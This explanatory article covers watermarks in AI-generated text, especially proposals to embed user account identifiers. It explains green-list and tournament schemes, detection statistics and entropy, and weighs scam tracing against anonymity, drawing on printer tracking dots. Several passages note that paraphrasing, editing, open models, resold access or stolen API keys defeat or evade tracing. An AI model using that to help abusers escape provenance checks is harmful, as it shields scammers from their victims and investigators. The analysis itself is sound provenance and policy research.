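# Tracing AI-generated text to individual users with embedded identifiers

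## How a hidden mark in generated text works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model chooses. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the right secret key can test for it. The provider, which runs the model and holds the user accounts, can use a watermark to recognise its model's output. Researchers have also devised watermarks that encode a number for each user account, so the provider could trace text found on a website or in an inbox to the account that produced it. Such tracing is still a proposal. The text watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 carry no user identifier.

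### Choosing the next token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield a different answer each time.

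Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and normally a random number decides between them. Suppose each has a probability of one half. The reader loses nothing with either word, so the provider can choose between them in some other way.

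To watermark text, the provider feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, and uses the output to guide the choice of the next token. Lecture notes from MIT define a pseudorandom function as one whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from those of a truly random function, except with negligible probability. The word choices therefore look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can rerun the function at each position in a finished text and check whether the words follow the pattern the key would produce. The check requires neither the model nor the original prompt.

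### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green list, the easiest scheme to follow by hand. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list with a fraction γ of all tokens and a red list with the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws a token as usual. Since the split changes with the preceding tokens, the token "grey" may be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next.

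Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the draw by e to the power δ. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, and the two were equally likely before, the odds become 7.4 to 1, and the model picks "overcast" over "grey" 88% of the time.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. Call the count G and the number of tokens T. A person who writes without knowledge of the lists lands on green only by luck, about γT times, and the count varies around that figure as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses. The test measures how far the actual count lies above the expected one, in standard deviations:

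z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If a text contains 140, the surplus of 40 divided by 7.07 gives a z of about 5.7, and unmarked text would score that high about 8 times in a billion. Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. The same 70% share of green tokens in a text of 50 tokens gives a z of only 2.8, which unmarked text reaches a few times in every thousand.

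Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4. Unmarked text crosses it about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-token text must contain at least 129 green tokens to cross it. They tested the scheme, with δ = 2, on about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, but tokens in real prose are sometimes not independent. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one chance assignment, and the test could wrongly flag a human author's text as watermarked. To prevent this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated phrase only once.

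The designer must also choose how many preceding tokens the function uses. With only one, an outsider could collect a large amount of output, tabulate which words tend to follow which, and reconstruct part of the pattern without the key. With five, changing a single word reshuffles the lists at the next five positions, so light editing damages the mark more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three for the basic scheme.

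### Changing only the source of randomness

A green list alters the model's probabilities. With δ = 2, a word that has a 1% chance rises to about 7% if it is green and its 99% rival is red. When the colors are reversed, its chance falls by less than one percentage point, so over a long text unlikely words appear more often than the model's original probabilities imply. Another family of watermarks avoids this by leaving the probabilities unchanged and replacing only the random draw. It dates to 2022, when a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a prototype built at OpenAI. Where several tokens are equally probable, his rule picks the one to which a keyed function assigns the highest value. The detector adds up those values over the whole text and checks whether the total is too large to be chance. Aaronson's later talk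 *Theory and AI Alignment* calls the general version the Gumbel Softmax Scheme.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, belongs to the same family. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the last four tokens to score every word 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two draws differ half the time. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins whenever they differ, so it comes out 75% of the time; with the scores reversed, it comes out 25% of the time. Averaged over many positions, "overcast" still comes out 50% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning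 word's score averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and the detector looks for that higher average. Dathathri and colleagues generally ran 30 rounds, each with its own scores. They also compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

### Entropy

Both families work only when the model can choose between several suitable next words. Anthropic contrasts the weather sentence with one that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" fits, so the choice of that word can't carry a watermark.

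Entropy measures this freedom. It is usually defined as the sum of −p log₂ p over all candidate tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and one other token has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

For the green-list test, suppose that each token is a choice between two equally likely words, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At a quarter of the positions both words are green, at another quarter both are red, and at the remaining half the model picks the green word 88% of the time. Overall, 69% of the tokens are green, or about 138 in 200, close to the count in the worked example above. Now suppose that the model gives one word all the probability at every position. About half of those words will be green by chance, so the count will be near 100 and z will be near zero, even though the software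 applied the watermark at every step.

Real passages lie between these two cases. In the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a passage about the Bee Gees reached a z of 12.7. A sports report scored −1.1 because the model had reproduced the original article almost word for word, which left it few choices. Program code and lightly proofread human prose also leave the model few choices, and so little room for a mark. The provider can set the rate of false positives (unmarked texts that the test flags) by choosing the threshold for z. The rate of misses is harder to control because, as *BiMark* (2025) notes, it depends on the entropy of the model's output. Misses may become more common as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

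### Zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks

The detectors described above measure only how strong the evidence is that a text came from a particular model. Researchers call the mark they detect a zero-bit watermark, because it carries no message beyond its own presence. A multi-bit watermark also carries a payload, a string of bits that the key holder can read back. The software uses the payload, along with the key and the preceding tokens, to determine which tokens to favour.

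If the payload is an account identifier, its length limits how many accounts the provider can tell apart. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 accounts and 32 bits distinguish about 4.3 billion. As a rough guide, Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) note in *Advancing Beyond Identification* that a five-character username takes 35 bits, at about seven bits per character.

Reading a payload requires much more evidence from the text than detecting a mark does. In a 200-token passage, a zero-bit test uses all the tokens to answer one yes-or-no question, while a 32-bit payload requires 32 answers from the same tokens. To identify an account, the decoder must read every bit correctly or repair the errors with error correction. A false positive in a zero-bit test wrongly attributes a text to a machine. An account identifier can also lead to a false accusation if the decoded number belongs to a customer who had nothing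 to do with the text.

### From the account to the lookup

The provider assigns an account number when someone registers or when a business obtains access through an API, an interface that lets its own software send prompts to the model. In the protocol that Yoo and colleagues set out, the user sends a prompt, and the provider embeds the number in the answer while generating it. This assumes that the request arrived under the right account and that the provider controls the sampling. Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own machines. Text from those models carries an identifier only if whoever runs them chooses to add one.

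The account holder may then publish the text, but so may a colleague who received it by email. The published version may also combine output from several accounts with sentences that a person wrote. Recovering a single identifier requires that one account's output make up enough of the passage, and contain enough entropy, to hold the whole payload.

Editing may come before or after publication, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking*, treat attack as a regular stage of watermarking, alongside embedding and extraction. How much editing a mark survives depends heavily on the scheme and the length of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed a strict version of the green list in which the software never picks a red token. Changing 200 tokens out of 1,000 can create at most 400 red ones, because each change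 can turn both its own position and the next one red, and z is still 6.3. A gentler watermark in a shorter passage is far more fragile. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Aaronson conceded in his 2022 lecture that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat his scheme. These figures all concern zero-bit detection, which requires less information from the text than recovering an identifier.

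Whoever wants a text traced has to bring it to the provider that holds the right key. The text gives no visible sign of which provider that is, and one provider's key can't test for another's watermark. The key holder tests whether a watermark is present and, if it is, decodes the payload. This description assumes that the decoding is exact, or that error correction has made it so, because a payload with one wrong bit is a different number, which may belong to another customer.

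Finally, the provider looks up the number in its records. It needs a table that matches each number to an account, but it doesn't need to store past prompts and outputs. It must keep the table for as long as someone might request a trace, and never reassign a number to another account. The lookup yields the details given at registration, such as a name, an email address or a means of payment. These may not identify the person who typed the prompt, because a family may share one login, a thief may have used stolen credentials, or an API account may belong to a company whose product passes on requests from thousands of its own customers. To identify that person, an investigator would need other evidence, such as connection logs or the company's customer records.

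## The case for tracing text to the account that produced it

In *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) make the case with a romance scam. A bot powered by ChatGPT courts its victims and tricks them into transferring large sums of money. A zero-bit watermark, which shows only that text came from a particular model, would do little to stop it. The victims trust the person they think they are writing to, so they won't test the messages for a watermark. A messaging platform might run the test and ban the bot, but the scammer can move to another platform. Once a victim discovers the fraud, the police, the platform and the provider may all have the bot's messages. They could use a zero-bit test to confirm that the messages came from ChatGPT, but not to find out which user was responsible. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly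 users at the time.

An account identifier would give them more to act on. The bot has to send its requests to ChatGPT through an account or API token (a credential sent with each request), and 28 bits can give each of 180 million users a different number. If the provider could read that number in the messages, it could cut off the scammer's access to the model, and the police or the victims could take legal action. Moving to another platform would no longer help the scammer, because the provider controls access to the model that writes the messages.

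The same reasoning applies to other kinds of deception. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, want providers to embed a user ID in generated text so they can trace fake news and phishing emails to their source, a use they call content source tracing. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, argue that a provider able to recognise its own text could monitor how people use its models, detect misinformation or harmful content, and intervene when necessary. A zero-bit watermark is enough to recognise the text, but to intervene against a particular customer, the provider must also know which customer generated it.

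Cohen and colleagues add that tracing need not weaken the detection of AI-generated text. They prove mathematically that, in their design, a short passage remains as detectable as before and a longer one can also be traced to an account. A spam filter could still check whether a message is AI-generated without revealing anything about the sender. The design also allows for people who pool their outputs, such as three users who write a shoddy legal brief together with ChatGPT. It is meant to identify at least one of them without implicating anyone innocent.

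### What tracing could achieve

The most direct benefit of tracing text is that providers can close accounts used for abuse. They already ban customers whose stored conversations show abuse, but some abuse isn't visible in those conversations. For example, a request for an affectionate message to a widower looks harmless, and the provider learns that the message was part of a romance scam only when the victim complains, perhaps months later. An identifier in the message would let the provider find the account that produced it.

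A ban achieves less when the abuser can easily get another account, and the evidence suggests that this is easy. Researchers at Google found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some of these sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the first account, according to 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese article about a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. A scammer who registers in their own name and pays full price has more to lose from a ban.

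An identifier could also show that one account produced texts that seem unrelated. Suppose that 50 product reviews appear on different websites under different names. If the provider finds the same identifier in all of them, it can act against the whole campaign at once. The comparison works even if the account holder registered under a false name. However, a single review may be too short to hold the identifier, and an investigator who combines several reviews must first guess which ones belong together. A campaign that spread its output over twenty accounts would look like twenty smaller campaigns. So far, this benefit is only an inference from how multi-bit watermarks work.

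A hidden mark deters only people who know about it and expect someone to read it. In a discussion of watermarks for AI models, *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial precedent from the iTunes Store. From the store's launch in 2003, Apple put the buyer's name, email address or account ID in each song file, where anyone with ordinary software could see it. In 2007 Apple began to remove its copy protection but kept the tag, so a leaked file could still be traced to its buyer.

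Liu and colleagues attribute the store's success to cheap songs, one-click purchases and easy syncing with the iPod. The history therefore suggests that customers will accept a personal tag in a product they like, but it provides little evidence about whether the tag reduced copying. Text also differs from music because a scammer can use any model that writes well enough, while someone who wants a particular song has to copy that song. If the mark drives a scammer from one provider to another, the first provider benefits more than the victims do.

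The identifier could give the police a lead or support a victim's lawsuit. Romance scams suit the method fairly well because they require a long correspondence, which the victim often still has. Cohen and colleagues support the argument for legal recourse with an example, not with data on arrests or recovered money. The victim usually also has a record of where the money went, so the identifier would add most when the payments can't be traced further, for instance past an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet. A court would then need jurisdiction over the account holder.

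The same lookup could help someone under suspicion. Suppose an employer suspects an employee of using AI to write an anonymous threat. If the payload decodes to a stranger's account, the employee has some evidence in their favour, though not proof, since they might have used the stranger's login. Finding no identifier wouldn't clear anyone, just as Anthropic explains that the test for its own zero-bit watermark can't confirm that a person wrote a text. Like the linking of campaigns, this benefit is inferred from the design.

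### Open models and borrowed accounts

Legal action and deterrence both require that the account lead to the person responsible, but often there would be no account. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, without registering with anyone, and can leave the watermark out. Gleichauf and Geer raised this objection early, in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that regulators might press the makers of the most popular models into a watermarking regime, but that open-source models "exist in no jurisdiction".

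Recent reports suggest that attackers do use such models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who use open models leave no identifier, and those who buy access through a reseller leave the reseller's identifier instead of their own.

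The NCSC report is about break-ins to computer systems, so its evidence on how attackers obtain models applies only indirectly to scam letters. But writing affectionate messages takes a less capable model than breaking into a network does, and an open model would probably be good enough. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, in which case the data in Anthropic's misuse reports would understate what these attackers do.

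Resellers give people without accounts access to the large providers' models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. The companies that make these models ban their use in China. The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. If a customer used Claude to write a scam message, an identifier in the text would lead Anthropic to the reseller's account, and only the reseller might know who sent the request.

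Many people can be behind a reseller's accounts. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes Poison Claude, a service that the identity-management company Okta found when it studied this market. The service apparently used promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business to sell discounted access to Anthropic's models. Okta's researchers observed almost 900 active users through a misconfigured interface.

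This kind of sharing also makes it harder to link texts to a single campaign. A set of fake reviews and another customer's homework could carry the same identifier if the reseller sends many customers' requests through one account, and a single campaign could carry many identifiers if the reseller spreads one customer's requests over several accounts. Many of these customers will have done nothing worse than break the terms of service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the growth of unofficial access to researchers and students whom regional restrictions or enterprise prices keep out of official channels.

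When access is stolen, the account that produced the text belongs to a victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for credentials that give access to language models. David (2026), summarising the report in *LLMjacking*, writes that some organisations have incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A service called Jet Night sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Thieves also use the keys themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security firm Bitsight found that an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums ran on stolen keys.

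Okta's study explains how thieves use malware to copy API keys and session tokens from a victim's browser. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has a valid one can take over the session without logging in or passing a second security check. Okta examined one set of stolen data posted on Telegram, which came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, and found thousands of tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys. The token count overstates the danger to AI accounts because, for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it includes tokens for general logins that also cover many other services.

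If someone generates a scam message through a stolen account, the provider can decode the payload perfectly and still name an innocent customer. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the mistake is in assuming that the account's owner generated the message. The trace would alert the customer to the theft, although a large bill, such as one for $100,000, would probably do so sooner.

### One API account, many users

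A trace can also end at an honest business, such as a company that runs a writing assistant for thousands of users on a single API account. If the company kept records matching each answer to a user, it could continue the search, but the provider would depend on its cooperation.

The company could instead give the provider a separate number for each of its users, which the provider would embed next to the account number. For an app with 10,000 users, this would add 14 bits to the payload, and the decoder would have to recover them from the same passage. The company would also control the numbers, so a dishonest company could attribute one person's text to another. The provider could close the company's account, but that would cut off thousands of users to stop one.

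### Checking who holds the account

Providers could link accounts to people more reliably by verifying their customers' identities, and Anthropic began doing this for some users in 2026. In April, it announced that it would ask them for a government ID and a live selfie through the verification company Persona. It updated its privacy policy to match on 8 June, effective 8 July, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. Users may see the request in "a few use cases", according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the company has not said what percentage of users will be asked.

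If an individual has passed the check, an account identifier could lead to their passport or driving licence, which is much better evidence of identity than an email address. An organisation has to supply its legal name, address and registration number, and the person completing the check must show their own ID. Anthropic does not ask in its instructions who uses the organisation's app, so it still would not know who the writing assistant's thousands of users are. A thief might also get past the check by using a stolen session token to take over an account whose owner had already completed it.

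Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Persona holds the images, and the two companies share them with outsiders only where valid legal process requires it. Under these rules, a scam victim could not learn who generated a message by sending it to Anthropic. The police or a court would have to demand the information.

The checks also drew complaints from well beyond the group of users they affected. Gizmodo describes fears that technology companies would make people prove their identity to use essential online tools. Persona's involvement added to the suspicion, because researchers had found the company comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists, and Discord had then abandoned its own plan to use Persona for age checks. Liu and colleagues point out that users who object to having their text labelled or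 traced can switch to another provider or run an open model. Verifying everyone would make a provider's identifiers more useful, but it would also give more users, including harmless ones, a reason to leave.

### Raising an abuser's costs

Cohen and colleagues accept that motivated attackers with enough resources can defeat watermarks, but argue that a watermark can still be useful because even a little extra work can make a bad actor's job much harder. They are writing about removing the mark, but the point also applies to avoiding an account. A scammer who wants to stay untraceable has to install an open model or find a seller of illicit access. The seller may disappear with the money, deliver a key that stops working the next day, or read every prompt. Some people won't take the trouble, and others won't think of it until it is too late.

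Gleichauf and Geer draw the opposite lesson from computer security, where defeating a defence often costs less than building it. Prices in the illicit market support their view. Okta found discounts of 70 to 90%, and Jet Night's price is $60 a month, compared with up to $200 for the most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Buyers therefore save money as well as hiding their identity. Avoiding a trace still involves extra effort and risk, but a seller who replaces banned accounts for free reduces both.

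Tracing might still help by putting pressure on resellers. If a provider traced a scam message to a reseller's account, it could close the account and interrupt service for everyone buying through it. Dagher and colleagues argue that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers, and traced messages could serve as evidence. More frequent bans would also raise resellers' costs, though they have plenty of room to raise prices in response. A reseller who offers a 97% discount could charge ten times as much and still undercut the official price by 70%.

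The reply about costs is most persuasive for abusers who use their own accounts and do not plan for an investigation. Someone who writes harassing letters with a personal subscription may never have considered that the text could be traced to it. The practical value of tracing depends heavily on how much harmful text comes from people like this rather than from people who already use open models or bought access. A professional romance scam ring seems more likely to belong to the second group, so the leading example is a hard case for the proposal.

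### Who wants user-level marks

The main advocates of user-level marks in text are academic researchers. No provider, government or campaign appears to have called for them publicly. Governments have shown more interest in whether a machine produced a text than in who used the machine. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order that told federal agencies to develop standards for detecting AI-generated content, and Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with an EU requirement to mark such content. A zero-bit watermark can serve both purposes. Anthropic reassures its customers that its watermark contains no user identifier.

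Liu and colleagues attribute providers' lack of interest to their incentives. A provider that marks text to prevent misuse risks losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Liu and colleagues see better prospects for marking where users want it themselves. In one of their scenarios, a university arranges for a commercial provider to summarise restricted documents, and each summary carries a hidden mark made with a key that only the research team holds. Liu and colleagues recommend that such marks include a document ID, a user ID and a timestamp, so that the owner of a leaked text can identify the person responsible. The university would know who had access, and it could require them to use the marked service for those documents.

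## The case for marking the model and not the user

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks in 2026, both chose a mark that identifies only the model. On 14 August, Anthropic told customers who had asked whether the mark could be traced to them that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Because the statement covers the key, it also rules out identifying customers by giving each one a different key. With separate keys, a provider could run the ordinary zero-bit test with each key in turn and identify the customer from the one that matched, even though the text contained no payload.

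OpenAI followed on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says views about its responsible uses are still developing. According to Rijo, the company's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal any prompts or conversations. This promise is narrower than Anthropic's, because it covers what the tool reports and not what the watermark contains. In principle, a detector could confirm that a watermark is present without reading a payload inside it. OpenAI's description of its method, textGrain, doesn't suggest that the watermark carries a payload, and the company plans to release the technology as open source, which will let outsiders examine the design. Without the key, however, they will have to take OpenAI's word for how it has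 set up the version in ChatGPT, just as Claude's users have to take Anthropic's.

### The reaction in August

Anthropic gave its explanation at the end of the week, a few days after announcing the watermark. Since that Monday, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. Business Insider spoke to four of them, and some showed it their cancellation confirmations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026).

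凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider report, gives a fuller account of their reasons. Some disliked having a lasting mark in their work and feared that clients would find out they had used AI, for example on programming projects. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, gave up a subscription that starts at $100 a month. He worried that his own writing would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations, and that this could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI.

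Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised the same problem, warning communications teams that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to tidy it up. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the EU law exempts text that a model has only proofread. Anthropic replied that the watermark is only in the words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects the grammar and punctuation of a page, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detected. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark. Villarroya was therefore right to worry about translation but had less reason to worry about spelling.

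It is unclear how widespread the discontent was. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations, and a few dozen posts are very few for a company that had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Most of the complaints also did not concern anonymity. A client already knows which programmer delivered the code, but the watermark threatens to reveal how it was written. An account identifier would add little to that. It would matter much more to people who write anonymously, and they are unlikely to object publicly on X.

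### Who can use the detectors

In August Anthropic planned a free service that would let users and third parties check text for Claude's mark. So far the detector is in a private preview, which Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes as open to eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups in the EU. Selected businesses can also use it if they must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Others can register their interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

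OpenAI accepts applications to use the detector from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI is keeping the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The company's tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone.

Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, one of the inventors of the technique, said he was "gratified" that the EU had passed its marking law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

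In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that many people are hostile to any use of AI, and that a detector gives them a way to accuse anyone who uses it. Masnick has AI review and edit his articles but doesn't let it write them, and he objects that a watermark ignores such distinctions and shows only whether someone used AI at all. Restricting access to the detector makes casual accusations less likely, but it also leaves most readers unable to check whether a text is AI-generated.

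The same choice would be harder if the mark carried an account identifier. A police force that runs Anthropic's detector today learns that Claude probably had a part in a text. If the detector also returned an account number, the police would be one step from the user's name, and so would every newspaper and university with access. A provider could avoid this by offering outsiders only the zero-bit test and decoding payloads itself. Cohen and colleagues' design allows that separation, but it would depend on company policy, which could change while marked texts are still in circulation.

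### The argument for anonymity

The first argument against hidden user identifiers is the number of people they would affect. Anthropic applies its watermark to the model itself, so the mark appears in every Claude product and in Claude's output through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because the company has not found a durable way to limit it by region. An identifier added the same way would go into everyone's text, since the provider can't tell in advance which customers will run scams.

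A nurse might ask a chatbot to turn her notes about avoidable deaths into a formal complaint, then send it to a newspaper unsigned. Although the facts are hers, the model chose the words, which contain the identifier. A dissident who writes every line himself faces the same risk if he has a model translate the text for foreign readers. Because an identifier needs a good deal of text, a two-line tip might be untraceable, while the long, detailed complaints that are most useful to investigators would be the easiest to trace.

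Leaving the identifier out of translations and edited text would protect some of these people. But scammers could then easily avoid the identifier by writing a crude message themselves and asking for a translation.

Because professional fraudsters can turn to resellers or open models, tracing would mostly catch people who use their own accounts and don't expect an investigation. Some of them are harassers, but others are like the nurse who writes one anonymous complaint in a lifetime and may never have heard of a watermark. Tracing would therefore do more harm relative to its benefits than we would expect from just counting scammers and whistleblowers.

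A provider could warn everyone about the identifier, which would be fairer and would deter some abuse. But if the warning makes a scammer hesitate, it may do the same to an employee with a grievance, or to a teenager who wants help wording an embarrassing question. Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, argues that societies easily make reasonable things unsayable, and that for most of American history gay people like her could hardly have admitted under their own names how they lived. She thinks protecting such people is worth tolerating the many vile things that others say anonymously.

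Nobody has measured whether an account identifier would change what people ask a chatbot to write. The closest evidence is about how surveillance affects reading. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. The readers had done nothing illegal, and most had no reason to think they were being watched individually. Reading an encyclopaedia is different from drafting a letter, so the effect may not be the same size. The August cancellations are weaker evidence still, though they do show that a few people will change tools over a mark that doesn't identify anyone.

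A tool built for one purpose may also be used for another. Masnick makes this complaint about the EU's marking rule. He says lawmakers wrote it with deepfakes in mind, but that it will now fall hardest on people who use AI properly. He also thinks the danger of deepfakes was largely overblown. Many would disagree, but his point about the tool doesn't depend on that view. A decoder that recovers an account number from a romance scam will recover one from an unsigned pamphlet just as well, and whoever controls the decoder decides which texts to run through it.

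### Tracking dots on printed pages

This worry has a precedent in colour laser printers, many of which add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. Each dot is about a tenth of a millimetre across. The dots are almost invisible on white paper in ordinary light, but they show up under a magnifying glass and a blue lamp.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worked out the code of one printer series, Xerox's DocuColor, in 2005 by comparing test pages. The printer repeats a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows across the whole page. Seven positions in each column encode a binary number, with a dot for 1 and a gap for 0. Five columns give the minute, hour, day, month and year of printing. Another four give the printer's serial number, at two decimal digits per column, enough to distinguish 100 million machines.

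The grid also includes simple error checking. The printer adds dots in the top row and one outer column so that every column, and every row below the top one, contains an odd number of dots. If dirt hides a data dot, its row and column each show an even number, and the missing dot belongs where they cross. Repeating the grid across the page gives further protection. Paper has plenty of blank space for these extra dots, but a text watermark has to fit its payload into the choice of words.

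Xerox developed the technique in the 1980s to reassure governments that feared people would forge banknotes on colour copiers. The public heard little about it until 2004, when Xerox researcher Peter Crean described it to PC World. The EFF published its decoding instructions the following year, so anyone with a DocuColor page and a magnifying glass could read the time and serial number. Government documents that the EFF later obtained suggested that all the major makers of colour laser printers had agreed to make their output traceable.

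Printer tracking dots go on every colour page, whatever the page shows. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned in 2005 that they would make it easier for governments to find dissenters who printed pamphlets. History supports part of this warning. Manufacturers put a mark meant for counterfeiters on everyone's pages, with hardly any public debate for about two decades. Proven cases of a government using the dots against a dissident are hard to find.

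The best-known case is that of Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who printed a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The FBI arrested her on 3 June 2017. Two days later, The Intercept published a scan of the report with the yellow dots still visible. Robert Graham, a security researcher, decoded them and found a printer's serial number and a printing time early on 9 May 2017, the date the FBI says Winner printed the report.

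The public evidence doesn't establish that the printer dots gave Winner away, though many accounts conclude that they did. According to the FBI's affidavit, which does not mention the dots, The Intercept showed a copy of the report to a government agency to check that it was genuine, and the agency noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed the pages and carried them out of a secure building. An audit then found that six people had printed the report, and that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her desk computer. Investigators may also have read the dots, since the government had seen the copy before the arrest, but the logs would have been enough without them. The case shows that a news organisation can publish a source's hidden mark without noticing it, but it is poor evidence that such a mark has ever exposed a whistleblower.

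A text watermark would be harder for a careful journalist to remove. The Intercept could have removed the dots by retyping the report, or perhaps by publishing a black-and-white scan. Retyping would not remove a watermark made of word choices, and every long verbatim quotation would reproduce part of it. To protect a source, the journalist would have to paraphrase the document, so readers could not see the original wording.

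### What a secret key protects

Supporters of identifiers can point out that printer dots lack a text watermark's main safeguard, a secret key. Xerox's code was obscure, but after one successful analysis, anyone could read the dots on any DocuColor page. Without the key to a text watermark, the nurse's employer could learn nothing about her account from the text of her complaint. Even with the key, the employer would need the provider's records to identify her.

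This protects the nurse well against a nosy colleague or a hostile stranger, less well against someone who can make the provider run the test, such as a court or a government, and not at all against the provider itself. For a dissident, the state is often the main danger. The nurse's safety would also depend on the provider's future conduct, because her complaint may stay online long after the provider has changed its owners or rules, or lost control of its key.

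A provider could limit that risk by keeping the table that matches numbers to accounts for only, say, two years. After that, the payload would remain in the text, but the provider could no longer link it to an account. Two years would still be enough time to trace most scams, but also most whistleblowers, since their adversaries usually start looking at once.

### Recognising a writer by style

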